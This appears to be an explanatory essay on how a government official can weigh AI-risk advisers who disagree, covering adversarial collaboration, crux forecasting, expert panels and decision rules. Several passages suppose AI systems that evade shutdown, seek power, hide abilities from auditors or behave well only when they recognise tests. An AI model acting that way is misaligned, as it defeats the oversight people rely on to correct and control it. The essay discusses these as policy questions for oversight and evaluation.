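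People who agree on which experiments to run may still disagree about what the results mean. Kahneman first tried the method about 40 years before his lecture, with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They designed many experiments on how people perceive motion, and most succeeded, but the two still disagreed about the role of attention and struggled to build a coherent theory.

A recent adversarial collaboration in psychology produced a clear answer, though no side won. Researchers disagreed about whether conservatives cling to their beliefs more than liberals do, whether people at both political extremes do, or whether there is no difference. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) describes how they agreed to measure rigidity by how little people changed their beliefs in response to evidence. They registered their plans in advance and ran two studies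 with 6,181 Americans in total. Conservatives were slightly more rigid, and so in many of the comparisons were people with extreme views, but the effects were so small and uneven that the team advised against broad claims of a strong link between politics and rigidity.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) contrasts enthusiasm for the method in principle with what happens in practice. The method is hard to apply to AI risk because nobody can run a decisive experiment.

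### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. Specialists and superforecasters still disagreed widely after its 2022 tournament, and some critics suspected that they had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, as does a later article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

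The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected this group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

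The participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls. In the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view, and then both looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also read recommended material and questioned outside specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

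| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Participants who raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| Participants who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

One more sceptic changed a figure, but only to correct a typing error. The concerned group's median went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times, but little of this change was due to the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, soon after the release of GPT-4. Another credited the discussions, and moved from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without wiping people out.

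Kahneman's pessimism would explain why so few people changed their minds, but so would a lack of new evidence. The participants learned little about AI during the eight weeks of discussion, though they learned a lot about each other.

Misunderstanding seems a less likely explanation for the disagreement. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and the organisers found that the lists largely matched. Both groups knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be hard and would require many things to go wrong, and that the concerned group thought alignment was unsolved and companies had reasons to be careless. However, the organisers did not ask participants whether the other group had understood them, and some complained that it hadn't.

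Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement was about more than AI. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, and thought many things would have to go right for people to survive. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on guests of the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones, and traces the dispute over existential risk mainly to causal ones. The official could sort the disagreements between A, B and C in the same way. A shared definition of "disaster" would remove the definitional ones, and the moral ones are not for technical advisers to settle, so a test can help only with the factual and causal ones.

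### Closer together over a thousand years

The two groups disagreed much less when they considered a longer period and a wider set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes at least one of these harms | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
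| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

These are separate medians, so the first three rows need not add up to the last. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median sceptic expected humans to remain the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this only until 2045.

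Nobody can score a thousand-year forecast in time to help an official, so the figures for this century are more relevant. The sceptics thought severe harm before 2100 was more than 60 times as likely as an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe, but about five times theirs for severe harm. Some sceptics objected to the label and said that even a 1% risk was high. An official who asked A and C only about extinction could therefore easily overestimate how much they disagree about the risks a government has to manage.

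### Who took part

The project may not show how a dispute between technical experts would go. Only two of the sceptics were specialists, so it had almost nobody like LeCun, whose doubts come partly from his own work on AI. The organisers also chose people who disagreed strongly but could discuss their views politely, which left out moderates and the most combative people. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended or approved many of the concerned participants. This probably brought in able advocates, but it also let people from one network help decide who would represent that side.

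Eleven people per group is also very few. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from each group to see whether the same questions would still rank as most important. The concerned group's top few questions stayed at the top, but most of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

### What a crux is worth

A **crux** is a question whose answer would change what a party believes about the main dispute. It is valuable if the answer is uncertain and would make a large difference. Let U be an existential catastrophe and C the event that the crux asks about. A consistent person's probabilities satisfy

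P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + [1 − P(C)] × P(U given not-C)

Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, gives a crux a 30% chance of happening, and would move to 30% if it did. To be consistent, the expert must move to (0.20 − 0.3 × 0.30) ÷ 0.7, or 15.7%, if it does not happen. The estimate therefore has a 30% chance of rising by 10 points and a 70% chance of falling by 4.3, so the expected size of the shift is 6 points. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would produce an expected shift of 32 points, so by this measure the crux is about 19% as informative as the oracle.

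Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic measure instead, because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than one from 15% to 18%. They defined the value of information as

P(C) × D[P(U given C), P(U)] + [1 − P(C)] × D[P(U given not-C), P(U)]

where D[p, q] = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)]. On this measure, the same crux is worth only about 2.5% as much as the oracle. That is close to the score of the concerned group's best question about the years to 2030, whose median value was 2.4%. The sceptics' best question scored 1.15%. These scores sound negligible, but a crux with a similar score can still be worth several percentage points to somebody who starts at 20%.

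The official can use the first equation to catch contradictions without knowing anything about AI. Suppose A puts the total chance of disaster at 0.1%, but also sees a 5% chance that auditors will find the system hiding its abilities and a 10% chance of disaster if they do. That possibility alone contributes 0.5% to the risk, five times A's total, so at least one of A's numbers must be wrong. Even in the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, for inconsistencies.

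The equation also means that somebody at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%. A's reluctance to name a crux that would bring A close to C is therefore not a sign of stubbornness. A may still be overconfident in estimating the risk at 0.1%.

### The strongest cruxes

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. The table shows some of the most informative questions, plus one about mathematics that has since become interesting. Each figure is a separate group median.

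| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Risk if yes / if no, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if yes / if no, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster from the tournament puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
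| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people like itself change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably not deference, because if people whose reasoning you trust have become worried by 2030, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. But the median sceptic would not react at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. An official should therefore ask A, B and C for cruxes about events, because a crux about respected colleagues would leave the official still having to decide whether to trust those colleagues.

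Several questions that are often debated in public were poor cruxes. Learning whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, or whether the US government would require testing before release, would not have changed the median estimate in either group.

The question about evaluators did most to bring the two groups together. One sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and one concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found the three abilities by the end of 2030, the sceptic's estimate would barely change and the concerned participant's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap from about 23 percentage points to 30. If they did not, the concerned participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19 points. The pair thought the second outcome more likely, so they could expect to end up about one point closer, roughly 5% of their disagreement.

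### Which cruxes have come true

The mathematics question is the clearest case. Its list of problems included the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems among Hilbert's and the Millennium Prize Problems, and AI passed that test in 2026. The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, which is a small point in their favour, although each forecast took at most ten minutes. But neither group had said it would change its risk estimate much in response. If everyone updated as they said they would, the median estimate would now be 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among concerned participants, the same as at the end of the project.

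Another crux was whether an AI system would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. It well might, given the near-tie on Metaculus in the summer of 2026, but the answer would do little to change either group's view of AI risk.

The more valuable cruxes are harder to resolve. The Hugging Face incident is relevant to the question about evaluators but doesn't answer it, because that would require a finding that AI can do all three things. "Evading shutdown" could also mean anything from renting space for spare copies on several cloud services to breaking into guarded computing centres. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous might imagine a system that resists a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine one that meets the wording on a technicality.

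A related crux was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it sought power, and its examples included autonomous hacking. The sceptics ranked it among their most informative questions. The Hugging Face incident shows how such a crux could fail. LeCun says the agents did what their operators had asked, so he could deny that they acted autonomously. The parties could also disagree about which responses by OpenAI count as disabling a system. The official's arbiter should test each crux on a few imaginary incidents beforehand, and rewrite it if A and C classify them differently.

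Christiano is one of the five researchers in the concerned group's top question. His November 2026 figures show no sign of a halving, though none of them was for an existential catastrophe by 2100.

Checking whether the participants have updated as they promised is much harder, because the report uses pseudonyms and most of the questions won't be resolved until 2030. But there were signs during the project that they might not. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because policymakers had started paying attention. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

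The promises also changed with the time people spent on them. One question concerned two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. When participants spent ten minutes on it, the median concerned participant expected their estimate of the risk to rise to 37% if both disasters happened. When they spent an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the median if the disasters did not happen. Some may have reasoned that early disasters would frighten governments into acting. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The official should therefore give the advisers time to think and ask for their promises twice, some weeks apart, before holding them to those promises.

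### What the official would learn about A, B and C

The case against using such a project to choose an adviser is that people can change their minds without being right. If A's estimate of 0.1% is correct, A should hardly change it, while an adviser who is swayed by every persuasive speaker would look open-minded. Advisers can also avoid having to revise their estimates by choosing cruxes that will probably never happen. The 2023 project could not show whether people who update more judge AI risk better, since nobody knows the true risk.

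These objections apply to rewarding advisers simply for changing their estimates. An official can instead check whether each adviser changes them as promised. Suppose an adviser who follows the evidence keeps such a promise 80% of the time, and one who is defending a fixed conclusion keeps it 30% of the time. A kept promise then multiplies the odds that the adviser follows the evidence by about 2.7, and a broken one divides them by 3.5. Other events in the meantime can justify breaking a promise, but the adviser should be able to say what they were. The pattern of changes can also reveal inconsistency. A consistent person's expected rises and falls cancel out, so a probable small fall has to be balanced by some chance of a larger rise. If C expects to lower an estimate a little after every meeting and sees no chance of raising it, C should lower it now.

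Officials can begin to assess advisers before the collaboration produces any results. The first rule tests advisers much as Sandman's questions about opponents' best arguments do, except that the opponents judge the answers. The search for cruxes provides a second test, because an adviser who can't name any possible evidence that would change their estimate is asking the official to take it on faith. Failing either test doesn't prove the estimate wrong, and passing both is a sign of honesty and care, not of technical judgment.

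The official could also gain something the 2023 participants never had, which is a result within months. A and B disagree about whether the system behaves well only because it recognises tests. Suppose they agree to hide tests among copies of real work, and an arbiter confirms that the system cannot tell them apart. They define a bad result as any serious unauthorised action, and all three advisers write down their expectations:

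| | Chance of a bad result | Risk of disaster now | After a bad result | After a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.04% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 12% | 2% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 25% |

If the official would accept a risk of up to 1%, a bad result would settle the decision, because even A's estimate would then be above the limit. If the limit were 10%, a bad result would turn B against release. The official could therefore agree on a response to each result before the test.

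The result would also be evidence about the advisers. A bad result would multiply by 15 the odds that B understands this kind of system better than A, whereas a good one would favour A by only 1.4 to 1. Neither result could narrow the gap between A and C much, since C would still be at 25% after a good one. But the official would at least know that the rest of C's estimate depends on something other than test recognition, and could ask for a crux about that.

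AI could reduce the work this process takes. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it to help scientists who disagreed about how strongly members of minority groups stand out to observers. For A, B and C, a model could suggest cruxes, check that each adviser's probabilities are consistent, and look for wording that two people might read differently. The model should not come from the company whose system is under review. The advisers should write their own summaries of each other's views, because a model's summary of C's position would not show the official whether A understands it.

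## Expert panels that judge on a government's behalf

Testing A, B and C, or getting them to agree on a crux, takes months and staff who know how to do it. Many governments will ask a panel of experts instead. The official then no longer has to choose between the three advisers, but whoever chooses the panel faces much the same problem.

A slight bias in choosing panel members can decide the panel's verdict. Suppose qualified experts are evenly split over whether systems like this one are safe to release, but the selectors find sceptics of AI risk a little more impressive, so each of 40 seats has a 60% chance of going to a sceptic. The sceptics will then have a majority 87% of the time, even if nobody acted in bad faith.

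### Two assessment reports

An assessment report summarises what researchers know about a subject, so that governments can debate policy using the same evidence. The best-known series comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists write the reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. There are now two such reports on AI, and governments don't have that power over either.

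The International AI Safety Report grew out of Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The British government chose Bengio to chair the report. Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair picks the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Canada, for example, nominated its Chief Science Advisor, according to the UK government's list of members. If the panel can't agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can put their views in a footnote or an appendix.

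More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, told a meeting in February that over 30 people had written sections and hundreds had reviewed them (transcript in Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026). The advisory panel had nominees from 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It gave "technical feedback only", so governments cannot easily weaken the report. But much depends on the chair, who decides whether the writers have the breadth of views that the rules require. A government that shares LeCun's view might object that the chair is among the scientists most worried about extinction.

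The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI spreads the choice of experts more widely. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats. The Secretary-General proposed a list that balanced expertise, region and gender, with no more than two members of any nationality. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The country with most of the leading AI companies therefore opposed the panel before it had produced any work, although two Americans sit on it.

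The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The UN panel's first report also cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly, including for its central point that governments must act on thin evidence or risk acting too late. An official who finds the same warning in both reports should therefore not count it twice. The UN report still adds something, because most of the panel's 40 members had no part in leading the International AI Safety Report and could have objected.

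### Interests and disagreements on the UN panel

Members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. But in July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report contained no declarations by individual members. It named the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. Other bodies go further. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and a standing committee reviews IPCC authors' declarations, though in confidence.

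Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counted four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These links do not show that anyone changed the panel's text, but outsiders cannot judge how much they matter without published declarations of interest. The critics disclosed connections of their own. Virginia Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the magazine that published the criticism has received money from the Omidyar Network.

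The panel's treatment of disagreement is a bigger problem for the official. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presented its first report as a "broad consensus", adding that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Readers cannot tell which points members disputed or how many members disputed them. The panel does give examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as jobs and productivity, but these do not include whether people could lose control of AI, which LeCun and Bengio disagree about.

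The founding resolution is partly to blame. Oweke, who represented a bloc of developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and left the panel to write its own rules. The panel then had three months between its first meeting and its first report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's earlier *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed recording dissenting opinions and holding a two-thirds vote where consensus failed. The panel could still adopt similar rules before its next annual report, which is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

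### The EU's standing panel

Assessment reports describe the whole field, but an official has to decide about one system. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a particular general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission's AI Office may then demand documents from the company or evaluate the model itself. The panel also advises the office on how to test and classify models.

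The Commission selects the members, who must be independent of any AI provider and publicly declare their interests. These requirements are stricter than the UN's practice, but they exclude company employees, who often know the newest models best. An official relying on the panel would also want to know how it handles disagreement among its members, which the Act leaves to more detailed rules. If an alert needed broad agreement, a few members who had noticed a real problem might be unable to send one.

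The EU AI Act's scientific panel is still new. It met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026, at its second regular meeting (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### How nuclear regulators use experts on earthquakes

American nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. A reactor must survive earthquakes so rare that nobody may have recorded one at the site, and seismologists disagree about how often such earthquakes happen and how hard the ground would shake.

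In the 1980s, two large studies estimated this hazard for nuclear plants in the eastern United States. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the regulator, and the electricity industry's research institute did the other. Their answers often differed widely, with Livermore's average estimates much higher. This was partly because one of Livermore's five experts on ground shaking gave figures so much higher than the rest that they dominated the average, just as C's 40% dominates the average of A, B and C.

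The regulator, the Department of Energy and the industry's institute then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). In 1997 it concluded that such studies go wrong more often because of poor procedure than poor science. Its procedure, also called SSHAC, has four levels, and the more demanding ones are for important and contested questions. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the regulator told plants in the western states to use Level 3.

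The main idea is to separate two roles that experts usually mix. A proponent argues for a particular theory. An evaluator has to set aside any favourite theory and represent the whole range of views that the evidence can support. A Level 3 study works roughly as follows:

1. The evaluators hold a workshop to identify the questions that matter most and the data available.
2. At a second workshop, proponents of rival theories present them and challenge each other's.
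3. The evaluators build a model with a branch for each defensible theory, give every branch a weight and explain the weight in writing.
4. At a third workshop, they see which branches drive the result and reconsider any they cannot justify.
5. A separate group of reviewers, who have watched from the start, judges whether the evaluators considered all the serious views and justified their choices.

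If the official used this procedure, A, B and C would be proponents. An evaluator who privately agreed with A would still have to work out the best case for C's 40% and give it a weight. If the evaluators gave A and B 45% each and C 10%, the average risk would be about 6%. If they gave A and B 40% each and C 20%, it would be about 10%. The choice of weights could therefore determine whether the official approves the release, but the evaluators' reasons would be in writing, and A and C could challenge them.

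An evaluator can also fail at the task without knowing it. Someone who finds C's argument absurd may give it 2% and sincerely believe that is fair. The word "defensible" is also harder to apply in AI safety than in seismology, where decades of measurements rule out many theories. Advisers in AI safety disagree about what would count as ruling one out.

SSHAC does not solve the selection problem either. The organisation that pays for a study usually appoints its leaders, and it may be the company with the most to lose. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, the utility that owned the reactors ran the study of their earthquake risk. The reviewers are the main safeguard, so who appoints them matters a great deal.

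The table compares the four bodies. None of them scores its experts on seed questions, as the WHO did with the classical model.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel | SSHAC study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the experts | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | The European Commission | Usually the sponsor and the project's leaders |
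| Conflicts of interest | Rules call for openness about contributors' interests | Members disclose them; the first report had no individual declarations | Members must be independent of AI providers and publish declarations | Evaluators must set aside their own theories; reviewers watch them |
| Dissent | Footnotes or an appendix | A general disclaimer | Left to more detailed rules | A weighted branch for each defensible view |
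| Scores for accuracy | No | No | No | No |

### The science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted experts to argue in public instead of negotiating a joint text. In 1967 he proposed what became known as the science court, and in 1976 a presidential task force he chaired published a plan for a trial run.

Each side would list the factual claims its case depended on, and the other would accept or challenge each one. The two sides would then cross-examine each other about the disputed claims before a panel of respected scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the dispute. The panel would publish its findings on the facts and leave the policy to elected politicians. Kantrowitz thought scientists who had taken a side could not also judge the case, however honest they were.

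The idea attracted much interest, but the federal government never ran the trial. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly, since choosing which facts to examine already favours one side. Others feared that a verdict would make uncertain science look settled, or that cross-examination would reward good debaters. Minnesota came close to trying it in 1977, when the governor offered a science court to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line, but the parties never agreed on its terms. Scientists could address whether the line might harm people's health, but the farmers also objected to having it forced on them at all.

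The same difficulty would arise with A, B and C. Judges could probably decide whether the system recognises tests, but they could not establish by cross-examination whether C's 40% is right, because nobody has the facts that would settle it. The first stage still seems worth copying, because a list of claims that all three advisers accept would take little effort to produce, and the official could see from it where the dispute begins.

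### The case for a consensus report, and against it

The best argument for a consensus report is that agreement between opponents is stronger evidence than agreement between allies. If two opponents both sign a statement, it has survived objections from people with good reason to look for faults. Such a report also makes it harder for a minister to pick the one scientist who supports a decision already made, and it helps countries with few experts of their own. According to the UN panel, most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

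The weakness of expert panels is that members who disagree can always agree on something vague. The UN panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions." A, B and C could all sign that sentence, and the official would be no closer to a decision. Asking each panel member for a probability would reveal their differences.

A consensus can also leave out whatever its authors cannot agree on, even if it matters most. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded any future speeding up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors did not think the research supported an estimate. They stated this openly, but a reader who saw only the range could easily mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case. The next assessment included an estimate of faster ice flow, and its projections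 were higher.

People outside the consensus are sometimes right. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. The commission published his findings as an appendix after he threatened to take his name off its report. Shuttles flew 135 missions in all, and two ended in disaster. An official who relied on the managers' lowest figure would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about a thousand.

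Most dissenters are not Feynman, but a large majority, like A's forty signatures, is weak evidence if its members did not judge independently. Suppose 40 experts are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and they split 30 to 10. If they judged independently, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right would be (0.6 ÷ 0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. But if they come from four schools of ten, and the members of each school always vote together, there are effectively four votes, split 3 to 1. The odds fall to (0.6 ÷ 0.4)², or 2.25 to 1, and the minority is right about 31% of the time. A panel should therefore publish who dissented and why, so that the official can see whether the dissenters have evidence that the majority lacks.

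### Whether panels give more accurate answers

Some evidence supports consulting a group instead of one eminent person. In the Australian and New Zealand workshops, the average of a group's estimates was usually at least about as good as its best-regarded member's. But those averages combined private estimates on questions with known answers. The result does not show that a text negotiated by a committee will be more accurate than its members' private opinions.

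None of the designs described here seems to have a proven effect on accuracy. The science court never sat, and the UN and EU panels are too new to have a record. Climate scientists have compared old projections of global warming with later temperatures and found that most matched well, but this mainly tests the climate models, not the IPCC's way of reaching agreement.

SSHAC has been used the longest, but its results are nearly impossible to check, because regulators care about shaking so strong that it may come less than once in 10,000 years. Geology occasionally offers a partial check, as it did at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the government planned to store nuclear waste. A Level 4 study there implied that ground acceleration might reach about ten times that of gravity once in 100 million years. Many geologists thought this physically implausible. Old, precariously balanced rocks nearby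 supported their view, since violent shaking would have toppled them. Representing every defensible view had apparently made the extreme estimates too high. If the same happened in AI, an inflated risk estimate might lead the official to refuse a safe system.

Governments could learn more about how good a panel's judgment is with little effort. Before the UN panel drafts its next report, each member could privately give probabilities for 30 questions that will be settled within a year, such as whether an outside evaluator will report a particular kind of failure. The panel could publish the spread of estimates immediately and the scores once the outcomes are known. The EU panel's alerts are even better suited to scoring, because each one concerns a named model that the AI Office can investigate. A record of alerts would not reveal the dangers the panel missed, so the office would also have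 to investigate some models that had prompted no alert.

Two bodies that distrust each other could measure how much selection matters by each appointing a panel and giving both panels the same question and evidence. The American earthquake studies of the 1980s accidentally came close to this. If one panel put the risk of disaster from the official's system at 0.5% and the other put it at 12%, the official would know that the choice of members or procedure had made a large difference. If both said 3%, it would be harder to attribute the estimate to who chose the panels, although both panels could still have made the same mistake.

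## Choosing a policy when no adviser can be singled out

Suppose the official has tested advisers A, B and C and consulted a panel, and the three advisers still put the risk at 0.1%, 5% and 40%. The official must still decide about the release, and one option is to ignore all three figures. Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

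### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a government must be able to explain why it restricts people, and they don't count an expert's probability estimate as an explanation. They think a forecaster can justify an estimate to a sceptic in only three ways: by citing similar past cases, by applying a reliable theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. They argue that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

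Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of many similar drivers. No such records exist for extinction caused by AI, and the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are little help in predicting whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. Gold made a similar objection to Hubinger's 10%, and it applies equally to A's 0.1%. But the official can't avoid relying on some estimate, because approving the release implies that the risk is low enough to accept, even if nobody writes down a number.

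Theory can sometimes substitute for a record of past events. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Nobody can model the risk from AI in that way, because it depends on future inventions and on how governments respond. This premise seems sound, and it is a good reason not to treat any of the three figures as a measurement.

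In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot settle such disagreements. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. They calculate that an assessor would need about a trillion predictions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better Brier score.

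The number is that large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 80,000 would be enough, or 800 if every event had a true probability below 1%. No adviser has a record like that, so the premise still holds, but it concerns telling small risks from tiny ones. It is therefore a stronger objection to A's 0.1% than to the claim that the risk is at least a few per cent.

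Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high estimate shows commitment to the cause. They accept that other biases could push estimates down, but set these aside because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. Their argument here depends more on this political principle than on statistics. People who might die in a disaster could use the same principle to demand that the government justify allowing the release. A reader commenting under the essay asks how, if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it.

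Planned Obsolescence partly defends the essay, although its author is very worried about AI. It compares science to a court that excludes hearsay. Both protect against bias, but they reach the truth more slowly than a perfect reasoner would. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, some eighty years before scientists came close to a consensus. The blog predicts that governments more willing to act on speculative arguments would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI rules. But it also warns that AI is moving so fast that waiting for scientific consensus could get people killed.

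### Asking how much the advisers don't know

A single probability can hide how much evidence an adviser has. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, based on those three sides. But you have evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, and you can't rule one out on four, the starred side and the three you haven't seen. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, and the gap between them represents your ignorance.

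He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These two answers, together with ignorance, add up to 100%. The probability is the evidence for disaster divided by the total evidence for and against it.

A's 0.1% could therefore mean very different things:

| A's answer | Evidence for disaster | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
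|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 0.09% | 89.91% | 10% | 0.1% | 10.09% |
| Poorly supported | 0.005% | 4.995% | 95% | 0.1% | 95.005% |

An official who got the second answer would learn that A is calm despite knowing almost nothing about the system. Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could have had equally strong evidence for catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it, even though their probabilities differed by a factor of 250.

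The method is more useful for questioning advisers than for reaching a decision. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If the remainder in each case represents ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If it represents evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule for combining their judgments gives about 4%, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange and varied results and that none is always best.

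### When the disagreement changes the decision

Suppose a release is worth 10 to the public and a disaster would cost 1,000. The official could also approve a conditional release, with restricted access and constant monitoring, which is worth only 6 but removes four-fifths of the risk. Refusal is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of disaster after an unrestricted release, the expected values are:

- Release: 10 − 1,000*p*
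- Conditional release: 6 − 200*p*
- Refusal: 0

Release is best if the risk is below 0.5%, conditional release is best between 0.5% and 3%, and refusal is best above 3%.

| Whose estimate is right | Release | Conditional release | Refusal | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1%) | 9 | 5.8 | 0 | Release |
| B (5%) | −40 | −4 | 0 | Refusal |
| C (40%) | −390 | −74 | 0 | Refusal |

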